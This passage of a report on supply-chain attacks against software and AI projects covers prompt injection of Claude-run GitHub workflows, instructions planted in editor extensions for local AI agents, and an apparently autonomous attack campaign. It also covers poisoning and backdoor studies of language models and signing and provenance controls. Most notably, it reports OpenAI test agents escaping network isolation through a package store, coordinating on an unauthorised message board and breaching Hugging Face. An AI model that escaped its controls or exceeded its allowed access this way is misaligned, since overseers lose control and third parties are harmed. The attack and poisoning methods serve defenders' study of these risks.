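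By default, the Claude Code action and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex run only for people with write access to the repository. A project that wants an agent to answer anyone else has to turn that check off. In Aikido's tests of the Claude Code action, turning it off almost always allowed an attacker to leak a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow kept the attacker's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with a tool. Codex was vulnerable only if the project also changed a second safety setting.

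Aikido says the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found. Aikido also sells a scanner for such flaws.

### From an issue title to a release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that runs in code editors. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it. The workflow could read the project's code but not change it. Beyond that access, the only valuable secret it could reach was a key for Anthropic's models.

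Those limits were not enough, because the job ran on the main branch and could write to the same build cache as the nightly release workflow. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could use an issue title to make Claude install a package, then poison the cache from inside the job and steal the publishing tokens when the nightly release ran. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed his package every time.

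A thief with Cline's nightly tokens could have published an official release without a maintainer's approval, which Cline had told Khan was required for production releases. This was possible because the two stores for editor extensions tied each token to the publisher, not to a single extension, and the nightly and production versions shared one package on npm.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email and wrote to the chief executive, but Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) says that staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials for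 npm and for one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. Apart from the version number, the only change was an installation step that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, to the user's computer. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. It then compared its npm packages with the source code and matched its extension releases to authorised workflow runs. It found no other unauthorised release. The editor extensions, which have about five million installations, were unaffected.

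Prompt injection was probably the attacker's first step, though neither Khan nor Cline has proved it. Khan noticed failures in the nightly release between 31 January and 3 February that resembled traces of his public cache-poisoning tool, so someone may have broken in before he published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) identifies a specific issue, with a prompt injection in its title, as the entry point. Khan says only that the issue workflow was the most obvious route, and Rizwan does not explain how the thief obtained the token.

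Cline removed its issue-sorting agents, stopped using caches in workflows with publishing credentials, and moved npm releases to trusted publishing. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs advises maintainers who make that move to disable the older tokens too (The Hacker News, 2026). In 2024, an attacker used an older token that Ultralytics had left active.

### Instructions for assistants inside official releases

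An attacker can also reach the AI agents on users' own computers by putting instructions for them into a release. This happened in July 2025 to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build configuration contained a GitHub token with too many permissions. The attacker used it to add code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

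Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* says the code ran when the extension started and was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line program. The planted instructions were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). A syntax error in the attacker's code stopped the call, so AWS concluded that nothing in its customers' systems had changed. AWS replaced the token and released a clean version, but its controls had failed to keep the code out of the official extension.

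The attacker who entered Trivy's repository in February 2026 tried something similar with Trivy's own editor extension. As Robert describes, version 1.8.13 contained instructions for local AI agents to write a report and upload it to a GitHub repository with a set name. The tampered extension was available for about 34 hours, until a former employee of Aqua revoked the publishing token. No public repository with that name exists, so the instructions may never have worked, although outsiders would not be able to see a private one.

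### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The same intruder had entered Trivy through an account called hackerbot-claw, created on 20 February 2026. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that it claimed to scan public repositories for 47 vulnerability patterns, check each result and then attack. It used only known weaknesses. Robinson (2026) lists pwn requests and command injection among its methods in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation.

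| Target | How the attacker got in, or tried to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Pwn request | Access token stolen, repository taken over |
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Pwn request | Token with write access stolen |
| Akri, a cloud project | Altered script, started by a comment | Code ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Command in a file name | Code ran, harmless commit on a new branch |
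| A Microsoft AI project | Command in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Command in a branch name | Command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | Prompt injection | Claude refused |

Sharma's post gives the number of successful attacks as four, five or six in different parts of the text. Cohen (2026) confirmed in *Hackerbot-Claw* that code ran at Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog later confirmed its own case, bringing the confirmed total to four, and Microsoft is a probable fifth.

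At Trivy, the attacker used the stolen token 19 minutes after the workflow ran. They made the repository private, put an empty one in its place and deleted every release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. At awesome-go, the first four attempts failed before the fifth and sixth worked, 18 hours after the attacker began.

It is uncertain how much of this an AI agent did by itself. The main evidence is the account's own description, and Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* says the attacker used OpenClaw, and links the campaign to a throwaway account apparently used to rehearse the attacks on a test repository. Somebody had to set the agent up and choose its purpose, even if it then found its targets alone.

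Datadog's timeline shows how little time a defender has. The first malicious pull request arrived at 05:26:25 UTC on 27 February, and the pipeline executed the hidden command 17 seconds later. Datadog also uses language models to check pull requests, but its system raised the alarm at 05:26:58, after the command had run. That command failed, but the attacker sent a second pull request 18 minutes later that let them add a commit to the repository.

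The commit did no harm because Datadog had limited what any workflow could change. Its rules protected tags, required a pull request for changes to the main branch, and prevented workflows from approving pull requests. The job had no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix the same day.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hackerbot-claw attacked projects that happened to have weak workflows. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system that it could not yet identify. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had happened during its own tests.

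OpenAI had been measuring its models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI's technical report says they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for other machines to install. They had already used Artifactory to message each other in May, and had caused an outage by compromising it in early July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, and that the agents also entered other companies' systems.

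The agents entered Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Two faults in the hub's automatic dataset processing let the dataset run code on a processing machine. Like a build runner, such a machine is exposed because it has to handle files from anyone. The agents then took cloud credentials and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face first reported access to some internal datasets and service credentials. According to a later account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to two security tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. The agents also read records of search queries. No other customer models, datasets or packages were affected.

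The evidence suggests that the agents did not alter any hosted model or dataset. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its own packages and container images were clean. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company found no unauthorised commits or workflow changes, and no database writes from the machines it examined, but warns that these findings don't prove the agents lacked write access. The agents had no obvious reason to change models, since OpenAI says they were trying to solve the test. An intruder with other aims might have used the same access differently.

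Two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. METR (2026) took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Nearly all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so its review contains little about the warnings in May. The review covers what the agents did and why, while the evidence that no model changed comes mostly from Hugging Face's investigation, which involved outside forensic specialists.

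Hugging Face used AI agents in that investigation to sort more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands in the logs, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

### Which controls have faced an attack

Hackerbot-claw tried four times to make Claude follow its instructions, through two pull requests at ambient-code that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md and two issues in another Datadog repository. Claude refused each time. Sharma calls Claude's refusals the only defence that held in the campaign, but in doing so undervalues Datadog's branch rules and overlooks the agent's limited permissions at ambient-code, which Sharma also describes. The agent there could only read issues and pull requests and post comments, so it could not have committed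 the attacker's text even if it had obeyed.

A project can't depend on a model refusing injected instructions, because an attacker can easily open more issues and keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite estimates that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance is 58.4% after only ten attempts.

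Keeping secrets and write access away from an agent that reads outside text limits the harm if it obeys malicious instructions in that text. The Google and Cline cases show how easily a project can overlook some of that access. Google's agent had few tools, but one of them could publish the job's secrets. Cline's agent could not change the code, but it could write to the cache. In June 2026, GitHub made the cache read-only for workflows that outsiders start, which should block that route. Datadog says its issue-sorting agent had no access to sensitive secrets or to the code, so a successful injection would have achieved little. The attack did not test this because Claude refused the injected instructions.

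Fernhill could also have the agent propose a result and a separate step apply it. In an example from Hamsen and colleagues, Claude reads a pull request's title from a file and writes one word to a second file. The next step stops the workflow unless that word is one of three permitted labels, and only the step after that receives the GitHub token. A program can check a label this way, but a person has to read a proposed code change. Because Datadog doesn't let workflows approve pull requests, an intruder in a real attack could add a branch but not merge it.

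Approving an agent's instructions before it reads them works badly because they may change in between. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan describes such a flaw in GitHub's Copilot agent, which works on issues that a maintainer assigns to it. An attacker could post a harmless issue, wait for the maintainer to assign it, and immediately replace the text, so that the agent read instructions the maintainer had not approved. Fernhill's staff should instead approve the finished change after reading it.

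Restricting network access has a mixed record. Sharma notes that hackerbot-claw's attacks all relied on connecting to the same outside domain. His company, StepSecurity, sells a filter for build machines and published a demonstration in which it blocked that domain, though not during one of the attacks. Such a filter would not have helped in Aikido's test on Gemini CLI, because the secrets left through GitHub, which the workflow needs to reach. OpenAI's agents tested network isolation much harder and got past it through the package store. If Fernhill runs an agent on an isolated machine, it has to protect any service that the machine can still contact.

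Separate identities for agents and release processes are the least tested of these controls. Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a different package name, from an account that can't touch the official one. Had Cline done this, a thief with the nightly token could have reached only people who had chosen nightly versions. Datadog's workflows create short-lived GitHub credentials with only the permissions each workflow needs, but the company doesn't report an attack that tested them. Fernhill could similarly give its agent an account that can only label issues. Staff could then revoke the agent's access without interrupting a release, and the logs would distinguish its changes from those of a colleague.

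## Code and documentation as poisoned training data

An attacker can also influence a model without touching Fernhill's pipeline, accounts or agents, by publishing text where language model developers are likely to collect it as training data for future models. The text may be code in a public repository, a documentation page or a comment under someone else's article. The attacker owns the page or has permission to post on it, so there is no break-in to detect.

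An attacker needs no access to plant training text, but needs write access to edit a dataset on a model hub. Like other poisoned data, planted text has no effect until someone trains a model on it, perhaps years later, whereas instructions planted for a coding assistant take effect as soon as the assistant reads them. Fernhill could be exposed through a base model that another company trained on web text, or through a coding assistant trained on public repositories.

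### From a public page to a training set

Text passes through several stages before a model learns from it, and planted text can drop out at any of them:

1. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, visits the page. Many developers use the pages that Common Crawl has already saved. For code, they copy files from public repositories.
2. An extraction program removes menus and layout and keeps what it identifies as the main text.
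3. Filters discard text that is in the wrong language, repetitive or poorly written.
4. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
5. The developer trains the model on what remains.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many planted comments would reach a training dataset. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with their own text, then ran the pages through tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters. At these rates, out of 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 would have comments, 244 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and 13 would reach the training set.

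This may be an overestimate, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. The planted text had little effect on whether pages passed the filters, since pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues ruled out advertisements as a route because ad content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

Code passes the filters more easily. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty code and text for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Three members of the team checked 164 code samples by hand and found errors in 66.5% of them, mostly broken logic and misused functions. The team ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters published for StarCoder2, a code model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with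 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Nearly all the faulty code had valid syntax, and the filters don't check whether a program does what it should.

For prose, the result depended heavily on which dataset's filters Zhang and colleagues used:

| Text | Passed FineWeb's filters | Passed C4's filters | Passed DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
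| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the poisoned text that failed broke the same rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Real documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, broke it even more often. A developer who relaxes the rule to keep more real documentation would probably let in more poisoned text too.

### Expired links and timed edits

An attacker who knows how a developer will collect training data can poison it without relying on chance. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this.

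The first attack works on image datasets distributed only as lists of web addresses and captions, so that each user has to download the images. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

Researchers bought several expired domains that had hosted dataset images, served no images from them and recorded the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

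The second method uses Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which developers download instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly, but a bad edit stays in the snapshot if it is there when the snapshot program reaches the page. The program went through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach most articles. From past edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits, and they thought that limits on editing and bans on IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker from reaching that figure.

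### Insecure code in comments and docstrings

An attacker may want a coding assistant to suggest insecure code whenever a programmer writes a certain kind of function. They could publish many files containing the insecure code, but a developer can find and remove such files with static analysis.

In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues avoided this check by putting the insecure code in docstrings, the comments that explain what a function does. Static analysis tools ignore docstrings because the computer doesn't run them, but a language model learns from all the text in a file. The attack, called COVERT, worked about as well as publishing the insecure code openly. Documentation generators such as Sphinx also copy docstrings onto web pages, so the planted text could reach a training set by two routes.

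The attack that gives the paper its name also hides the most suspicious word in the code. The attacker publishes several copies of an example, replacing that word with a different random one in each. The same random word appears in the nearby text that serves as the trigger, so the model learns to copy a word from the trigger into its suggestion. If a later trigger contains the original word, the model can complete the insecure code even though the poisoned files never contained it in full. This version had a lower success rate, 20.42%.

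Filters still do not reliably detect code poisoned with these methods. When Zhang and colleagues ran TrojanPuzzle's samples through the StarCoder2 filters, the poisoned files passed at most 3.3 percentage points less often than the clean originals.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

Earlier experiments on language models usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

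Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents were a tiny share of the training text. Language models process text as words and parts of words, called text tokens here to distinguish them from access tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 text tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was about 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion text tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train a 600-million-parameter model.

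If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would take about 7,000 documents of this length for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one. The attack would get harder as training data grew. If about 250 documents are enough regardless of size, more data doesn't make the attack harder, and it gives the attacker more places to plant the text.

Graf and colleagues estimate that to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set through comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages and post on the roughly 6,400 that have comment sections. For 155,000 poisoned pages, the attacker would have to try about 120 million and post on 4 million. Even the lower figures probably understate the work, because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words and Souly's poisoned documents were many times longer.

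Someone who publishes their own repositories controls the entire contents of each file. If a developer collected those repositories and they held about 270 such files, 250 would remain after filtering at the pass rate that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. So if Fernhill fine-tunes a model on letters that outside contractors have labelled, adding more good letters may not protect it from a contractor who supplies bad ones.

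### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes. The team put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the experiment did not test whether a developer's filters would catch them. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

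Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The effect gradually weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through every stage of training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion text tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands.

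The strongest trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a user's computer without the attacker putting it there. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. With the file path as the trigger, the largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, produced the command for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

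The successful poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as commit messages, manuals and forum answers. When the documents instead showed example conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. An attacker could publish this kind of technical writing in a repository or on a documentation site.

These results don't show that 250 documents could make an agent run commands. In one test, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, which implies that the 0.1% in the main experiment was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and in another run with 20 times as much poison, the agent produced the command for only 0.8%. Both runs used the weaker trigger, so the number of documents the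 stronger one needs is unknown.

Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions faded more in larger models. They again poisoned 0.1% of the training data, using text that favoured one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after clean fine-tuning. In the smallest model, 7.4 of the 18.6 points remained.

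It is therefore unclear whether larger models are more or less vulnerable. The two studies planted different behaviours and trained the models differently afterwards. A backdoor may last longer because clean examples rarely contain its trigger, so later training is unlikely to correct it. Neither study used a model close in size to the leading commercial systems.

### Planted text outside the laboratory

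Planted text has already reached a public training dataset. In Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three sites that feed generated text to crawlers. They then searched a part of FineWeb, a dataset built from earlier crawls, covering more than 443 million documents. They found one page from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages.

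That page is evidence that the route works, but it is weak evidence of harm. Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the text they found. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so the study doesn't show how much text other users of the tools have got into the archives.

A tool called Slopinator packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, but Zhang and colleagues did not trace its files into a training set. They report a 93.6% pass rate on the assumption that a developer has already collected the code.

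Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had poisoned two image datasets through expired domains, using downloads up to August 2022 for the larger dataset. The only suspicious case they found was a domain whose new owner had replaced the original images with advertisements.

### What the controls cost

A dataset publisher can prevent the expired-domain attack by recording a hash of every file, so that the user's software can reject any file that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes. The hashes only help if the software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

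Strict checking also discards files with harmless changes, such as resized images. One 2018 dataset had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Publishing a full copy of the data avoids this loss but adds storage costs and can raise copyright and privacy problems. Neither method helps if the text was poisoned before the publisher took the snapshot, as it would be in an attacker's own repository.

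Wikipedia could make timed edits harder by copying articles into its snapshots in random order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that spreading a random snapshot over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit, if the attacker didn't keep restoring it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. These estimates come from past edits, and the study didn't test either measure on a live snapshot. The measures would mean slightly older data and more work for Wikipedia. A delay would protect much less against malicious code on GitHub, because an attacker's own repository has no outside editors to correct it.

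Developers can also choose sources by reputation. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Zhang and colleagues suggest blocking sites that people publicly identify as sources of poison, which would have excluded all three of the sites they found in Common Crawl. This takes little effort but misses attackers who keep quiet. A stricter rule, such as accepting code only from well-known projects, would exclude many small, honest ones, including Fernhill. Neither study measured how much poison these rules would stop or how much useful text they would remove.

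Deduplication is already a normal part of preparing training data, so using it against poison adds little work. It works against attackers who repeat themselves. One of the three sites in Common Crawl reused a small set of pages, and deduplication reduced its 179 saved copies to 55 distinct documents. Across the other two sites, it removed only 16 of 525 copies, because their software generated fresh text. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication made no difference to their planted comments. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents, which would also make them hard to remove as duplicates.

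Detecting poison by its statistical traces is difficult for a similar reason. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) notes that the traces many detection methods rely on become clearer as the poisoned share of the training data grows. An attack that needs only a few hundred documents therefore leaves only faint traces.

Fernhill can keep its own fine-tuning data under version control and require a second person to approve every change. Fernhill would also record where each letter came from, who labelled it and which version of the dataset went into each model. If a contractor's labels later turned out to be false, staff could identify the affected models, remove the letters and retrain. None of these experiments tested this control, and a reviewer could still approve a well-disguised example. The main burden is staff time, which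 is manageable for a few thousand letters but not for billions of web pages. If the poison is in a base model that Fernhill downloaded, Fernhill can't tell from its own records which text caused the problem, and the company that trained the model might have to retrain it from scratch.

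## What signatures and build records prove

Fernhill's records can tell its own staff which letters went into a model, but a hospital also needs a way to check the files it downloads. Many projects publish signatures and build records for this purpose. A hospital might want evidence for four separate claims about Fernhill's package:

- nobody has changed the file since someone signed it;
- the signer was Fernhill;
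- Fernhill's release workflow built the file from Fernhill's public source code;
- that source code is harmless.

Signatures and build records can support claims about a file, its signer and its build, but they can't show that the code is harmless, because a malicious file can be signed in the same way as a safe one.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash reveals a changed file only if the hospital got the hash from somewhere the attacker couldn't edit. If Fernhill publishes the file and its hash on the same page, an intruder can replace both.

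A digital signature avoids this problem with a pair of keys. Fernhill keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Its signing program calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The hospital's program recalculates the hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if even one byte of the file has changed.

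A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with access to Fernhill's private key signed it. A thief who copies the key, or an intruder who controls the workflow that uses it, can produce equally valid signatures.

The hospital also has to refuse unsigned files, or an intruder can leave the signature off. This rule can block legitimate files when a project fails to sign them by mistake. LiteLLM once published a container image (a ready-to-run copy of a program and everything it needs) without a signature, and warned that users who verify images could not upgrade to it.

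### Sigstore's short-lived keys and public log

A private key that stays in use for years gives thieves years to steal it. Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets a project sign without storing one. If Fernhill used it, each release would go like this:

1. The release workflow creates a new pair of keys and gets an identity token from GitHub, as in trusted publishing.
2. It sends the public key and the identity token to Sigstore, which issues a certificate linking the key to that workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
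3. The workflow signs the package and discards the private key.
4. It records the signature in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones.

The hospital can verify the package long after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the package was signed while the certificate was valid. But the hospital's program also has to check that the certificate carries the expected name. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own account, so a valid signature from a stranger proves only that the stranger signed the file.

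Fernhill's staff can also watch the log for signatures in their workflow's name and investigate any they didn't expect, although the release may already be public by then.

### Build records and the SLSA levels

A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a file was produced. It typically contains the file's hash, the source repository and commit, the workflow and the build service. It is evidence that a particular workflow built the file from a particular source, but the strength of that evidence depends on who could have written or altered the record.

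SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how far a build record can be trusted. At build level 1, the project publishes a record of the build, which may be unsigned and is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so an attacker can't convincingly alter the file or its record afterwards. Level 3 is meant to protect the build while it runs. The service has to prevent builds from influencing each other, including through a poisoned cache, and keep the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps.

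These levels apply to the build, not the code that goes into it. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code, which cover how a project controls changes to its repository. The highest level requires a second person to review each change.

### Rebuilding a package and retraining a model

With a reproducible build, the hospital doesn't have to trust the build service. Fernhill would pin the versions of its tools and remove details that vary between builds, such as timestamps and file order. Anyone could then build the same commit and compare the result with the published package bit by bit, and any difference would need an explanation.

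Retraining a model to check its published weights rarely works, because small rounding differences build up during training. Fernhill could reduce them by fixing the random choices, the software versions and the exact hardware, but an outsider with different graphics processors would probably still get different weights, and couldn't tell whether rounding or an intruder had caused the difference.

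A signed training record is still useful. Fernhill could list the hash of the dataset, the commit of the training code, the settings and any base model, then sign the list together with the hash of the finished weights. Staff and users could then tell which models came from a bad dataset. An intruder who replaced the weights on the hub would also need a matching record with a valid signature.

But nobody can confirm from the record that this data and code produced these weights. The hospital has to trust whoever ran the training and the machine that wrote the record. It could retrain the model and compare the two versions' answers, but that comparison could easily miss a hidden trigger.

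### Signing models

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation published OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification for signing models. A model often consists of many files, so the signing program hashes them and signs the list of hashes. The signature goes in a separate file alongside the model. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a company's own certificates or Sigstore.

A user's program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list, which can cover the weights, the configuration, the model's Python code and the chat template. A commit hash on Hugging Face also covers all these files. The signature adds evidence of who approved them, and that evidence doesn't depend on the hub account. Someone who stole Fernhill's Hugging Face token could upload new weights, but couldn't sign them as Fernhill without also getting into its signing system.

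NVIDIA, which helped develop the specification, began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in 2025. IBM includes a signature file with its Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, which are still the clearest example of signed models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face doesn't require signatures, so most of its models presumably have none.

Signing would have done little to stop the attackers who have used model hubs so far. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed it in their own name, and only a user who required OpenAI's signature would have noticed the fake.

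| Evidence | File unchanged | Who signed | How it was made | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from a separate, trusted place | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes | Yes, unless someone else could use the key or workflow | No | No |
| Provenance attestation | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, as far as the build service is reliable | No |
| Matching rebuild | Yes | No | Confirms the source | No |
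| Signed training record | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | Only as the signer describes it | No |

### Why TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations

In the TanStack attack of May 2026, files from a poisoned build cache ran inside the project's real release workflow and published 84 malicious packages with valid build records. The records were accurate because the packages did come from TanStack's workflow, running on its main branch at a genuine commit. A verification tool checking those records would have found nothing false in them.

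The attestation did not list the files that the workflow restored from the cache. It also couldn't show that the tests had failed, because it records how a build started and what it produced, not whether the result met the project's requirements.

Read strictly, SLSA level 3 forbids two things this attack relied on. One build had placed files in a cache that another build used, and a build step could take the identity token from the runner's memory. A valid signature on the build record doesn't prove that the build met level 3's requirements, so a user who requires level 3 has to check that separately.

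### How LiteLLM tightened its releases after March

The malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026 is a harder case because the company had rebuilt its pipeline only months earlier to prevent tampering. After the attack in March, the company stopped all releases for a week. According to the release notes for *v1.83.0*, it completed a forensic review with the outside firms Mandiant and Veria Labs during that pause.

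IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade-press report, lists the safeguards LiteLLM had in place by October. Releases went through a private repository and trusted publishing. LiteLLM signed its container images and prevented anyone from moving their version tags. Only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish.

LiteLLM had also planned to add SLSA provenance, so that users could verify that a release came from the company and that nobody had silently changed it afterwards. The malicious version, 1.107.0, would have met both conditions, because it came from LiteLLM's own pipeline and the attacker had no need to change it after publication.

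### From a leaked key to the owner's account

According to Wang, whose analysis of 23 October is the company's definitive account, the attack began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and sent pull requests. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

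It still worked four and a half months later. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that the agents used for their pull requests. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so the attacker had an owner's access to every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Wang says it doesn't do this for tokens of this type, which GitHub's command-line program creates.

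The attacker then added workflows to branches of internal repositories to collect more secrets. In this way, they obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and gained access to several other internal systems, where they mainly looked for keys to AI services.

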